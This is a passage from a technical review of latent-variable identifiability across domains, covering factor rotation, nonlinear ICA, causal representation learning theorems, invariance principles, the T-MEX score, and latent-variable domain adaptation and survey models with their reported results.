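In the first domain, the abilities are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Another researcher might describe the same students by their overall ability s = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and their verbal leaning t = (z_1 − z_2)/√2. These are also independent with variance 1, and the tests become

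x_1 = (3s + t)/√2 + ε_1,  x_2 = (3s − t)/√2 + ε_2.

Both descriptions imply the same distribution of scores. Replacing the abilities with s and t rotates them by 45 degrees (with a change of sign), and any other angle would work too. Adding more tests does not help, because their loadings can be rotated in the same way.

Suppose a second domain has the same loadings and noise, and the abilities are still uncorrelated, but z_1 has variance 4 and z_2 has variance 1. In this domain, s and t both have variance 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A model that requires uncorrelated factors in both domains therefore excludes s and t. Rotating z_1 and z_2 by an angle θ gives factors whose covariance has size 1.5 |sin 2θ|, which is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Those rotations only swap the factors or change their signs. Fixing the factor variances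 at 1 in the first domain determines their scale.

If both variances rise to 4, s and t also have variance 4 and remain uncorrelated. The second domain then excludes nothing.

The observed scores show the same difference. Since the noise is the same in both domains, it cancels when we subtract one domain's variances and covariance from the other's:

| Variances of z_1 and z_2 in the second domain | Rise in Var(x_1) | Rise in Var(x_2) | Rise in Cov(x_1, x_2) |
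|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 and 4 | 15 | 15 | 12 |

In the first row, the whole rise comes from z_1, and 12, 3 and 6 are 3 × 2², 3 × 1² and 3 × 2 × 1. We can therefore tell that z_1 affects the two tests in the ratio 2 to 1. The numbers in the second row are three times what both abilities together contribute in the first domain, so we can't use them to separate one ability from the other.

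The two ratios also have to differ enough to detect. If they were 1.1 and 1, the correlation between s and t would be about 0.05. With 500 students, the standard error of that correlation would be nearly as large, even if we could observe the abilities directly.

The argument requires the abilities to be uncorrelated in the second domain too. If the model allows any correlation there, s and t with a correlation of 0.6 are as acceptable as z_1 and z_2, and the ambiguity returns. Requiring zero correlation is a serious restriction, because latent variables are usually correlated when one causes another.

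Some assumptions can rule out rotation with data from a single domain. Moran and Aragam describe *anchor features*, which are observed variables that depend on only one factor, such as a pure vocabulary test. Two anchor features for each factor are enough. Assuming that the factors are independent and not normally distributed also rules out rotation, because rotating such factors generally makes them dependent.

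### Nonlinear measurement

With a nonlinear measurement function f, the ambiguity is much larger. For any invertible map m, the latent variables m(z) and the function f(m⁻¹(·)) produce the same x as z and f. Assumptions about the latent distribution exclude some of these maps, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone excludes too few. For example, if z consists of two independent standard normal variables, m can rotate each point z around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. The new coordinates are again independent and standard normal, but each depends on both of the old ones.

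Domain labels help because the measurement function is shared. When f is invertible and has no noise, the density of x is the density of z times a factor for how much f stretches or compresses the space around that point. This factor is the same in every domain, so it cancels in a ratio:

p^B(x) / p^A(x) = p^B(z) / p^A(z).

The left side can be estimated from the data. Suppose again that the variance of z_1 rises from 1 to 4 and that of z_2 stays at 1. The logarithm of the right side is then a constant plus (3/8)z_1², so comparing how common an observation is in the two domains gives the absolute value of its z_1. Once z_1 is known, independence and normality determine z_2 up to its sign. If both variances rise to 4, the logarithm is a constant plus (3/8)(z_1² + z_2²), so the comparison gives only the distance from the origin, which the twisting doesn't change.

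With a third factor, a change in z_1 alone would not be enough, because z_2 and z_3 could still be mixed together. The more latent variables there are, the more ways the domains must differ. The general theorems that Moran and Aragam review assume that the latent distribution given the label belongs to an exponential family, a class that includes the normal distribution. Under these theorems, the data determine the latent variables up to a linear change, or under stronger conditions up to a separate change of each variable. The label can be a domain or something else, such as a time.

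The cancellation depends on noise-free, invertible measurement, which many of these theorems assume. The earlier slope calculations showed that domains with the same p(y|z) already share a prediction rule under such measurement. The theorems are therefore strongest where a new domain needs the least correction, and they offer less for a ten-question survey, where noise makes re-estimating p*(z) worthwhile.

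### Latent variables that cause one another

If latent variables affect one another, determining them also requires recovering the causal graph, and most theorems restrict how domains may differ. A *hard* intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a *soft* one only changes its mechanism. Moran and Aragam report a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues that, even with linear measurement, recovering the graph can require at least one intervention on every latent variable.

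Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, argue that real domains rarely satisfy the usual restrictions. In genetics, for example, many interventions reduce a gene's activity without cutting it off from its causes. They want a theorem that allows soft interventions and lets several mechanisms change at once, without requiring us to know which ones changed. Some earlier work assumes only that we know which domains share a target. For interventions on single variables, Ng and colleagues prove that this amounts to knowing the targets, because we can label each latent variable by the group of domains that target it.

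Their comparison with earlier results includes the following cases. "General" changes meet all three requirements.

| Latent causal model | Measurement function | Changes between domains | Each latent variable may be mixed with | Latent graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Hard, on one variable at a time, two per variable | Nothing | Complete |
| Any | Any | Soft, on one variable at a time, with known groups | Its surrounding parents | Complete |
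| Linear | Linear | Soft, on one variable at a time | Its ancestors | Only who is an ancestor of whom |
| Any | Linear | General | Its ancestors | Only who is an ancestor of whom |
| Any | Any | General | Certain causes, effects and other causes of those effects | Links without directions |
| Additive normal noise | Any | General | Its surrounding parents | Complete |

The last row is the new result. "Any" measurement function means any smooth, invertible function without noise. A *surrounding parent* of a latent variable is a direct cause of both that variable and each of that variable's effects. In the graph z_1 → z_2 ← z_3, z_2 has no effects, so both its causes are surrounding parents. The theorem recovers z_1 and z_3 separately, each up to a curve, but the estimate of z_2 may depend on all three variables. Under the earlier result for general changes, every estimate could mix all three.

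The proof uses derivatives of log p(z). A second derivative with respect to two different variables is zero if they are independent given all the others, which reveals which variables are linked. It does not reveal the direction of a link, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Ng and colleagues get the direction from third derivatives. If z_i has no effects among the latent variables, it appears in log p(z) only through the term

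−(z_i − f_i(causes of z_i))² / (2σ_i²).

If z_i has no effects, differentiating the log density twice with respect to z_i leaves the constant −1/σ_i², so differentiating again gives zero. If z_i has effects, it appears inside their nonlinear functions, and the third derivatives are generally not zero. The method finds a variable without effects, takes the variables linked to it as its causes, sets it aside and repeats the search on the rest.

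This requires the mechanisms to change in many different ways. With n latent variables, E links in the undirected graph, T triangles in that graph and S variables without effects, the theorem asks for at least

3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1

domains. That is 14 for the chain z_1 → z_2 → z_3 and 18 for z_1 → z_2 ← z_3. A chain of ten variables needs 56, and ten variables that are all linked to one another need 284. An international survey might supply 56 domains, but a study of five hospitals would fall well short even for three variables. These are the numbers for which the proof works, and fewer domains may be enough in particular cases.

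The theorem also requires every latent mechanism to change between at least two domains. Otherwise, the derivatives for the unchanged variable would not differ between domains. Sparse shifts make it easier to adapt to one new domain, but the training domains may not be enough to identify the latent variables if they leave some mechanism unchanged. The mechanisms also cannot all be linear, because the third derivatives would then be zero.

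Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three latent variables and two graphs, and recovered both graphs. The estimates of z_1 and z_2 each followed one true variable closely, while the estimate of z_3 was blurrier, as the theory allows. The simulated mechanisms were piecewise-linear networks, which lack the smooth third derivatives the theorem assumes, so the simulation tests the method more than the theorem. They did not test the method on real data. In a revised version from April 2026, they withdrew an earlier claim that their result was stronger than one by Jin and Syrgkanis. That result achieves the same recovery but requires known groups of single-variable changes (the second row of the table).

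### Invariance as a common principle

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that many of these theorems share one idea and derive 30 existing results from it. The idea is that some property of a group of latent variables stays the same across certain datasets, but would change if any other variable were mixed in. This property can be the variables' values, as with the features of one object photographed under different lighting, or their distribution, which may stay the same between two domains.

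Their main theorem requires a representation to preserve the known invariance and to keep all the information about the invariant group of latent variables. Such a representation recovers the group up to an invertible transformation, without mixing in variables from outside it, a property called *block-identifiability*. The variables within the group may still be mixed with one another.

In the two-ability example, a combination az_1 + bz_2 has variance a² + b² in the first domain and 4a² + b² in the second. These are equal only if a is zero, so requiring an unchanged distribution singles out numerical ability. If both variances instead rise to 4, no combination keeps its distribution, so the principle identifies neither ability.

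This approach has trouble with the variables that change, which matter most for re-estimating a latent distribution. Yao, Rancati and colleagues prove that variables outside every invariant group are generally not identifiable. They may be identifiable if they are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder loses no information, as with verbal ability above. A variable that changes between two domains may stay the same between two others, but the theorem requires knowing which datasets share an invariance. The framework does not directly cover the theorems that developed from nonlinear independent component analysis with auxiliary labels.

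The invariance can arise without a real causal intervention. To show this, Yao, Rancati and colleagues simulated the chain z_1 → z_2 → z_3 and then gave z_2 a new distribution, while z_3 still depended on the old value of z_2. No physical intervention would do this, but the distributions of z_1 and z_3 stayed the same. An existing method for interventional data recovered a block that explained 86% of the variance of z_1 and 87% of that of z_3, but only 7% of that of z_2.

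They also used videos of ants from an experiment on whether a chemical changes grooming. A classifier labelled the behaviour, and they estimated the treatment effect from its labels. When only some of the experiments had human annotations, ordinary training gave an average bias as large as the effect. A penalty on differences in error between experiments cut this to 20% of the effect, though too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. This shows that enforcing an invariance can help on real data, but not whether the network recovered the latent variables.

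### Why a stable relation to the label is not enough

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* that the invariance used by invariant risk minimisation does not reveal the latent causes of the label, even under very generous conditions. In their setting, latent variables z cause the label y through a function f, and an invertible, noise-free function g turns z into x. Both functions stay fixed across infinitely many domains, in which interventions set all the latent variables to every possible combination of values.

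These domains determine the predictor with the smallest worst-case error, f(g⁻¹(x)), but not g⁻¹ itself, which maps x to the latent variables. For any invertible map Ψ, we can replace the representation g⁻¹(x) with Ψ(g⁻¹(x)) and the rule f that predicts y from it with f(Ψ⁻¹(·)). The two changes cancel, so the predictions are identical in every domain.

Requiring the prediction rule to be linear does little to determine the latent variables, because a single label constrains only one direction in the latent space. If y = z_1 + noise, replacing z_2 by z_2³ leaves the rule linear. If y = z_1 + z_2 + noise, one can distort the difference z_1 − z_2 while keeping the sum z_1 + z_2. Bing and colleagues note that having at least as many labels as latent variables could solve the problem, but then the labels would determine the latent variables without any need for invariance.

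This is consistent with the unifying theorem, which guarantees recovery of a block only up to an invertible transformation, and Ψ is such a transformation. Separating the variables inside the block requires further information, such as different invariances for different variables or restrictions on their distributions.

### Learned representations as measurements

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, treat an encoder's outputs as new measurements of the latent variables, much as a psychologist treats test scores. An output *exclusively measures* a latent variable if it depends on that variable and no other. An identifiability theorem then predicts a pattern of arrows from latent variables to outputs, which researchers can check against data.

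Their *T-MEX score* does this in three steps:

1. Write down which latent variables each output should depend on.
2. For every output and every latent variable, test whether the two are independent given all the other latent variables.
3. Count the pairs for which the test result disagrees with the expected pattern.

A perfect encoder can still score above zero, because statistical tests make mistakes. Let α be the rate at which the tests find dependence where there is none, and β the rate at which they detect real dependence. If the expected pattern is correct, the expected score is at most

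α × (number of absent arrows) + (1 − β) × (number of arrows).

For an output that should measure z_1 but not z_2 or z_3, the bound is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 when α = 0.05 and detection is perfect. If the tests detect real dependence only 90% of the time, the bound rises to 0.2.

The usual measures of success are harder to interpret when latent variables are related. One such measure is R², the share of a latent variable's variance that the output explains. Suppose z_2 equals z_1 plus independent noise, where z_1 has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. A perfect measurement of z_1 alone then has an R² of 0.8 for z_2, although it contains no information about the noise. Joshi and colleagues found problems with other measures. The *mean correlation coefficient*, which pairs each latent variable with an output, reached 0.97 for outputs that mixed the latent variables together when those variables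 were strongly correlated. A popular disentanglement measure gave a perfect score to an encoder that had lost nine of ten variables.

In a simulation, Yao, Huang and colleagues used an encoder's output to adjust for a hidden confounder, z_1, when estimating the effect of one observed variable on another. They compared a well-trained encoder, a poorly trained one, and a version of the first with z_2 and z_3 deliberately mixed in. The averages over 50 simulated datasets were:

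| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for z_1 | R² for z_2 | R² for z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The score of 0.12 is consistent with the bound of 0.1, since its standard error is about 0.05. The deliberately mixed encoder has a good R² for z_1, and its R² values for the unwanted variables are even lower than those of the well-trained encoder. But its T-MEX score for contamination is the worst possible, and the bias in the estimated effect followed T-MEX more closely than R².

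The score was computed for 2,400 models on the ant videos, and those with an accuracy above 80% were analysed. Models with a score of 0 had less biased estimates of the treatment effect than models with a score of 1 (p = 0.0047). The score requires samples of the true latent variables, which here were human annotations of grooming. There are no such samples for the cultural values behind a survey. The experiments also concern treatment effects, so they do not show that a low score predicts accuracy in a new domain.

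### How much identifiability prediction needs

Much of the ambiguity does not affect prediction, because an invertible change of z only relabels the latent states, much like renumbering hidden subgroups. Suppose verbal and numerical ability both have variance 1 in one training domain and variance 4 in the other, so that the data cannot distinguish them from overall ability and verbal leaning. A model that uses overall ability and verbal leaning predicts later grades exactly as well as one that uses verbal and numerical ability, as long as it can fit any variances and correlation in the new domain. Bing and colleagues make the same point about their impossibility result.

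Some causal questions can also be answered when latent variables remain mixed. Yao, Huang and colleagues show that a block of confounders can stay mixed if the representation loses no information about them. Estimating the average effect of a treatment on a latent outcome is more demanding, because even a nonlinear transformation of the outcome alone changes the size of the effect.

*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) distinguishes between inferring hidden variables from the input ("abduction") and using them to help predict the label ("deduction"). It argues that old domains can inform prediction in a new one when only the deduction step is invariant. This fits the two clinics, where the inference from a test result to the disease changes with prevalence but the consequences of the disease may not.

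Good predictions are weak evidence about a network's internal representation, because different representations can predict equally well. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a construction that adds any extra information, such as the make of the scanner, to the representation and has the final layer ignore it. Every prediction stays the same, but a representation that contained no scanner information now does. Predictions can therefore establish a property of the representation only if every permitted representation that produces those predictions has it.

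Agreement between separately trained networks does not show that they have recovered the true latent variables either. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes representations that are consistent across training runs from those that match the true latent variables. It proves approximate consistency for a broad class of models, but needs additional assumptions about the data-generating process to prove that consistent representations also match the true variables.

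In a new domain, the choice of latent variables matters most when data are scarce. Suppose verbal ability has variance 9 there and numerical ability still has variance 1. A model that uses the true abilities has to update one number. A model that uses overall ability and verbal leaning has to update three, because both variances become 5 and the covariance becomes 4. With ten latent variables, if each variable in the model combines all ten true ones, a change in one true variance could require updating all 55 variances and covariances.

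A modeller without enough data might assume that the latent variables are independent in the new domain, as Liu and colleagues cautiously guess for domains without any data. That assumption holds for the true abilities but not for the mixed pair, overall ability and verbal leaning. Treating the mixed pair as independent, each with variance 5, implies that numerical ability has variance 5 instead of 1. For a test that measures only numerical ability, with noise variance 1, the slope for estimating that ability would be 5/6 instead of 1/2. This adds 0.22 to a mean squared error of 0.5, even though the two models were equally good in both training domains.

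## Latent-variable models fitted across domains

Applying the argument requires fitting a model that separates p(x|z) from p^e(z). Two overlapping teams did this in 2021 with closely related models. Sun, Wu and colleagues used the Latent Causal Invariant Model, in *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, and Liu and colleagues used the Causal Semantic Generative model. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, a 2025 conference paper reissued in April 2026, lets more of the data-generating process vary between domains. Garg and colleagues (June 2026) fit a model to survey answers, with no label to predict.

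These studies measure different things, and only some of them measure prediction in a new domain:

| Study | Data used from the new domain | What the experiments measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | None | Match with known latent variables in simulated data; accuracy in a held-out domain |
| Liu and colleagues | None, or unlabelled inputs | Accuracy in a held-out domain |
| *A General Representation-Based Approach* | Unlabelled inputs | Accuracy in a held-out domain |
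| Garg and colleagues | No new domain | Match with known latent variables and shifts in artificial data; fit to the training domains |

### The parts of the model

Take photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow. Both 2021 models split the latent variable z into a part s that determines the label (the animal's shape) and a part v that affects only the picture (the background). The two may be correlated, for example if a photographer mostly finds dogs on grass. The model of Sun and colleagues has four components:

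- The *decoder*, p(x|s, v), turns a latent state into a distribution over images. It is the measurement model, and all domains share it.
- The *label model*, p(y|s), is also shared. It has no direct access to v.
- The latent distribution, p^e(s, v), is separate for each domain. It describes how common each animal is and how often it appears on each background.
- The encoder, q^e(s, v|x), works backwards from an image to its likely latent states. By Bayes' rule these depend on the latent distribution, so the encoder also receives the number of the domain.

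### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of every image together with its label,

p^e(x, y) = ∫ p(x|s, v) p(y|s) p^e(s, v) ds dv.

With a neural network as the decoder, this integral is too hard to compute. A *variational autoencoder* avoids the problem by maximising a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability. For this model, the bound is

log q^e(y|x) + E[ (p(y|s) / q^e(y|x)) · log( p(x|s, v) p^e(s, v) / q^e(s, v|x) ) ].

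The expectation E averages over latent states drawn from the encoder's distribution for the image, and q^e(y|x) is the average of p(y|s) over the same states. The first term is the usual classification objective. The second is large if these states reproduce the image well and are common in the domain, and it penalises an encoder whose distribution is narrower than the image justifies. The bound is exact when the encoder gives the true distribution of the latent states.

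The ratio in front of the second logarithm weights each latent state by how well it predicts the label. Suppose the encoder gives a blurry picture a 60% chance of showing a cat's shape and a 40% chance of a dog's, and the label model is right 90% of the time. If the label is "cat", then q^e(y|x) is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The cat states get a weight of 0.9/0.58 = 1.55 and the dog states 0.1/0.58 = 0.17. Weighting raises the chance of a cat's shape to 0.93, so the decoder learns almost entirely about cats from this picture.

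Training maximises the sum of these bounds over all domains. It fits each domain's latent distribution to that domain's images, and fits the decoder and the label model to the images from all domains.

The objective does not require s to represent the animal. The model could also store the background in s, which would even help it predict the label if nearly all dogs stood on grass. As in invariant risk minimisation, differences between domains in the proportion of dogs on grass discourage this, because all domains share one p(y|s). Unlike invariant risk minimisation, this model also has a separate latent variable for the background, because the decoder needs the background to reproduce the picture.

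### Predicting from the decoder alone

A new domain has no latent distribution or encoder of its own yet, so Sun and colleagues use neither. For each new image, they search for the values of s and v that make the image most probable under the decoder, with a penalty on large values. They draw random candidates, pick the best and improve it step by step. The label model then predicts y from the resulting s.

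This uses p(x|z) in a new domain without any data from that domain, but it does not compute the predictor that the argument for sharing requires, because that predictor also needs p*(z). In both clinics, a positive test is more probable for an ill patient than for a healthy one, so without the penalty the method would classify every patient who tests positive as ill, although only a third of those who test positive at clinic B are ill.

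The penalty acts like a latent distribution that is the same everywhere. In the admission example, with a noise variance of 1, maximising −(x − z)²/2 − λz² gives the estimate

z = x / (1 + 2λ).

The first domain needs a slope of 0.5, which λ = 0.5 gives, and the second needs a slope of 0.8, which λ = 0.125 gives, so no single λ is right for both. With λ = 0 the estimate is x itself, as in Bartlett scoring. For sharp images the difference hardly matters.

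### What splitting the latent variable adds

Sun and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of images, always in a domain that supplied no training data. The cats and dogs came in 8 or 14 training domains with different mixtures of grass and snow. In the coloured digits, colour matched the label 95% and 99% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The brain scans showed healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease, and the domains differed either in age or in the level of tau, a protein associated with the disease. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

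| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | Latent-variable model without the split | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, 8 training domains | 60.3 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Cats and dogs, 14 training domains | 59.3 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| Coloured digits | 91.9 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 96.6 |
| Brain scans, by age | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| Brain scans, by tau | 64.3 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 67.3 |

The full model also beat three other methods, which the table omits. The version without the split is the most useful comparison, because it has the same number of parameters as the full model. Splitting z into s and v added between 0.7 and 3.0 points. With 14 domains of cats and dogs, the full model was 7.1 points ahead of ordinary training, but the version without the split was already 5.0 points ahead. On the brain scans, the gain from splitting could be chance, because it is small relative to how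 much the scores varied between runs.

Ordinary training does far better on these coloured digits than the 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported. This is because no labels were flipped here, so the shape determines the label and colour is less useful to a network.

All these tests change the latent distribution but largely keep the measurement the same. The cat and dog photographs come from one collection, split in different proportions, and the brain scans come from one research project, split by patient characteristics. The experiments therefore show that the model works under the kind of shift it assumes. Using a different scanner at another hospital would change the measurement too, which these experiments largely don't test.

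Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model recovers the true latent variables in simulations, where these are known. With the same total amount of data, the estimates matched the true variables better when the model kept the domains separate than when it pooled them, and better with five domains than with three. They measured the match with the mean correlation coefficient, which can be high even when the estimates mix the latent variables together.

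### One encoder for two latent distributions

Liu and colleagues train on a single domain, or on several pooled into one. When they fit a new latent distribution, p*(s, v), to unlabelled images, they also keep training the decoder and label model on the labelled ones.

This seems to require two encoders, one for each latent distribution. They avoid the second with Bayes' rule. If q* is the encoder for the new domain, the one for the old domain is

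q(s, v|x) ∝ q*(s, v|x) · p(s, v) / p*(s, v).

This is prior correction in reverse. At clinic B, the odds of disease after a positive test are 0.5. The odds before the test are nine times as high at clinic A, so the odds after a positive test there are 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, as before. The neural network's training objective includes the same ratio, so labelled images from the old domain can train an encoder for the new one. The version that assumes s and v are independent in the new domain works the same way.

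Besides the shifted digits, they used two collections of pictures. ImageCLEF-DA has 12 classes of photographs from three sources, and Liu and colleagues chose four transfers between sources on which earlier methods had done poorly. PACS is the benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches mentioned earlier, and each style served once as the new domain. Averaging their results gives:

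| Method | ImageCLEF-DA | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 85.7% |
| Latent-variable model, training distribution | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| Latent-variable model, s and v independent | 83.7% | 88.0% |
| Latent-variable model, re-estimated distribution | 84.3% | 88.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fitting the latent-variable model. Changing the latent distribution for the new domain, the step the argument supports, added about one point on ImageCLEF-DA and less than half a point on PACS. The gain over ordinary training on PACS was also uneven, at 6.5 points for cartoons before any adjustment, while photographs did not improve.

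The comparison with other adaptation methods also depends on the data. On the centred digits, four existing methods that also used unlabelled test images scored between 40% and 42%, slightly below the 43% from ordinary training. Liu and colleagues suggest that these methods strengthened the misleading signal from the digit's position. On ImageCLEF-DA, however, the best of the four averaged 83.8%, half a point below the re-estimated model.

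Liu and colleagues chose their settings using held-out data from the training domain, so the test labels did not influence the choice. They also report that a version without the split between s and v did worse in every test.

### Keeping the effects of the label

In the two 2021 models, the label is an effect of s and has no effects itself. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* places the label among the latent variables, where it can have both causes and effects. The function that turns latent variables into images is still noiseless and the same in every domain, but every other mechanism, including the label's, may change.

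To predict y, the method keeps three groups of latent variables: the causes of y, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Given these, the remaining latent variables carry no further information about y. In the paper's example with pictures of horses, the label depends on features such as the head, and the presence of a horse makes a saddle more likely. The prediction combines the three groups:

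p*(y|x) ∝ p*(y|causes) · p*(effects|y, other causes).

Invariant causal prediction would keep only the causes of the label, since the relation between horses and saddles may vary across domains. This approach keeps the saddle in the model and gives each domain its own parameters for how the saddle relates to the label.

The method has to separate the three groups so that it can describe the change between domains with few parameters. If horses simply become rarer, only the first factor changes. A model that combines the groups has a single rule for predicting y from all of them, and unlabelled images do not show how that rule has changed. When the groups are separated, unlabelled images can determine the new parameters if few parameters change and the effects differ enough between classes. This extends the calculation that recovers clinic B's prevalence from its share of positive tests.

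In practice, the method takes features from a pretrained image network as input, so its decoder reconstructs those features rather than the pixels. Variational autoencoders model the three groups of latent variables. Each domain also has two short learned vectors, one for the mechanism that generates the label and one for the mechanism that generates the label's effects. The final classifier receives the three groups and both vectors.

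| Method | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the labelled domains only | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| iMSDA, a latent-variable method from 2022 | 76.2% | 93.5% |
| New method | 77.3% | 93.7% |

Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. The 1.1-point gain over iMSDA on Office-Home is larger than the variation between runs, but the 0.2-point gain on PACS is not. These scores cannot be compared with those of Liu and colleagues on PACS because the image networks and training procedures differ.

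How much the latent-variable model contributes is less clear. Without any of the losses that train the autoencoders, the method still reached 75.9% on Office-Home, 7.1 points above training on the labelled domains alone. The autoencoders added only 1.4 points more. The scores of the older methods come from an earlier paper, so differences in training set-up could explain part of the gap. The method also has five loss weights, with different values for each test domain. If these were tuned on test labels, the comparison would favour the new method.

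The experiments also do not meet the theory's conditions. For n latent variables, the theorem that separates the groups requires at least 2n + 1 domains, plus one for every direct link among the latent variables and the label. Four latent variables would need at least nine domains, but each benchmark has only three labelled ones. The accuracies therefore measure how well the trained network predicts, but do not show that its three groups are causes, effects and other causes.

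### A mixture with shared components

Garg and colleagues use a much simpler measurement model, which makes it easier to see what the data have determined. Each of L latent variables has K ordered levels, and the observed variables follow a linear factor model:

x = m_0 + m_1 z_1 + … + m_L z_L + noise.

The vector m_1 contains the loadings of all the questions on the first latent variable, and m_0 contains their intercepts. The noise is normal, with a separate variance for each question. Each combination of levels therefore produces a normal distribution of answers with a fixed mean, and these distributions are the mixture components that all countries share. With three latent variables of three levels each, there are 27 components.

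The latent variables have a fixed order, and each may depend on all the earlier ones. With three variables of three values each (27 states), the first needs 2 probabilities, the second 3 × 2 = 6 and the third 9 × 2 = 18, for a total of 26. These probabilities define the *base mechanisms*, one for each variable. A yes-or-no indicator for each country and latent variable records whether the country departs from the base mechanism. Where it does, the model adds a country-specific shift to the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

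To rule out very small shifts, Garg and colleagues add a minimum-size rule to the sparse prior on the indicators. Any shift must change the latent variable's distribution by a *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of at least 0.1, whatever the values of the earlier variables. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero if they are the same. If half the people are at the higher of two levels, the rule allows only shifts that raise this share to at least 71% or lower it to at most 29%. For computational reasons, the program uses an approximation that is accurate when the two levels have nearly equal shares. When the share at the higher level is 10%, the approximation allows a rise to 21%, even though the exact divergence is about 0.05, which is below the minimum.

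The justification is that no method can reliably detect a tiny shift in a finite sample. They prove that a test on N observations can keep the sum of its two error rates at η or below only if the divergence is at least

2(1 − η)²/N.

For 500 people and η = 0.1, this is about 0.003, which corresponds to a change from 50% to 54%. The threshold in the model is about thirty times as large, so finite samples alone do not require it to be that large. A real change from 50% to 60% would be easy to detect among 500 people with known latent states, but the model must either omit or exaggerate it. If countries differ in many moderate ways, the rule restricts the model substantially.

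### Searching through the possible orders

The order of the latent variables represents their causal order. The measurement model cannot determine this order, since swapping the labels of z_1 and z_2 along with their loadings leaves the distribution of x unchanged. The order has to come from the latent distributions. As argued earlier, a wrong causal direction turns one change into several, which the sparse prior makes improbable. The posterior distribution therefore has a separate peak for each order, six for three latent variables, and the peaks differ in height.

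A standard *Gibbs sampler*, which repeatedly redraws one group of unknowns given all the others, tends to stay at the peak it finds first. Garg and colleagues use *sequential Monte Carlo* instead:

1. Draw many complete guesses, called particles, from the prior.
2. Let the data count a little more, and give a higher weight to particles that fit them well.
3. When a few particles carry most of the weight, copy the good ones and drop the bad ones.
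4. Move every particle with a round of Gibbs sampling, and return to step 2 until the data count fully.

Because the data count for little at first, the particles can spread over several peaks before they settle.

### Recovery and fit in synthetic data

The main comparison used ten synthetic datasets. Each had three latent variables with two levels, nine observed variables and twelve domains of 500 observations. Three domains followed the base mechanisms, and each of the other nine had a shift in one latent variable.

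*Intervention error* is the average difference between the inferred and the true indicators. *Measurement error* is the average absolute error of the loadings and intercepts. Its "any order" version is computed after reordering the latent variables to match the true ones as closely as possible. *Predictive fit* is the average log probability that the fitted model gives to an observation, so higher is better.

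| Method | Intervention error | Measurement error | Measurement error, any order | Predictive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.260 | 8.45 | 4.95 | −13.3 |
| Gibbs sampling | 0.341 | 9.77 | 4.41 | −19.1 |
| Variational inference | 0.606 | 9.03 | 9.00 | −1078.0 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, no size rule | 0.547 | 10.51 | 8.64 | −12.0 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, all shifts allowed | – | 10.89 | 7.19 | −10.5 |

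Removing the size rule doubled the intervention error, because the model then inferred many shifts that did not exist. Even with the rule, the error was 0.260, slightly worse than the 0.25 obtained by answering "no" every time, since only 9 of the 36 indicators are truly "yes". The size rule therefore prevents false alarms, but the result does not show that the model can find the real shifts.

Sequential Monte Carlo must often have put the latent variables in the wrong order, because rearranging them lowers its measurement error from 8.45 to 4.95. For comparison, setting all the loadings and intercepts to zero would give an error of roughly 8 or 9, judging by the sizes that Garg and colleagues drew them from.

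The comparison is unfair to variational inference (the approach behind the image models), which appears to fail completely. The method lacked the size rule, and its optimiser took 2,000 steps that each changed a loading by about 0.001, so it could move a loading by only about 2 in total. The important loadings had an average size of about 24.

The two versions with fewer constraints fit the data better but recovered the latent structure less well. Garg and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, in which a freer model explains the data with additional shifts, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Separate latent distributions for twelve domains have 12 × 7 = 84 parameters, and an unnecessary parameter typically raises the log probability of the fitted data by about half a unit. Across 6,000 observations, 84 unnecessary parameters would raise the average log probability per observation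 by about 0.007, but it rose by 2.8. Since the data came from a process with sparse shifts, a well-fitted sparse model should do almost as well as a free one. The sampler probably often failed to find the best fit under the constraints. The Gibbs sampler's much lower score for the same constrained model also suggests this.

Either way, predictive fit here measures how well the model predicts the observations it was fitted to, not new observations, let alone those from a new domain.

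### The World Values Survey

For real data, Garg and colleagues used the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022. They selected the 37 questions that at least 99% of respondents had answered and dropped everyone with a missing answer, which left 85,851 people, between 382 and 4,018 per country. Fitting a model with three latent variables of three levels each, using 1,000 particles, took about nine hours on a computing cluster.

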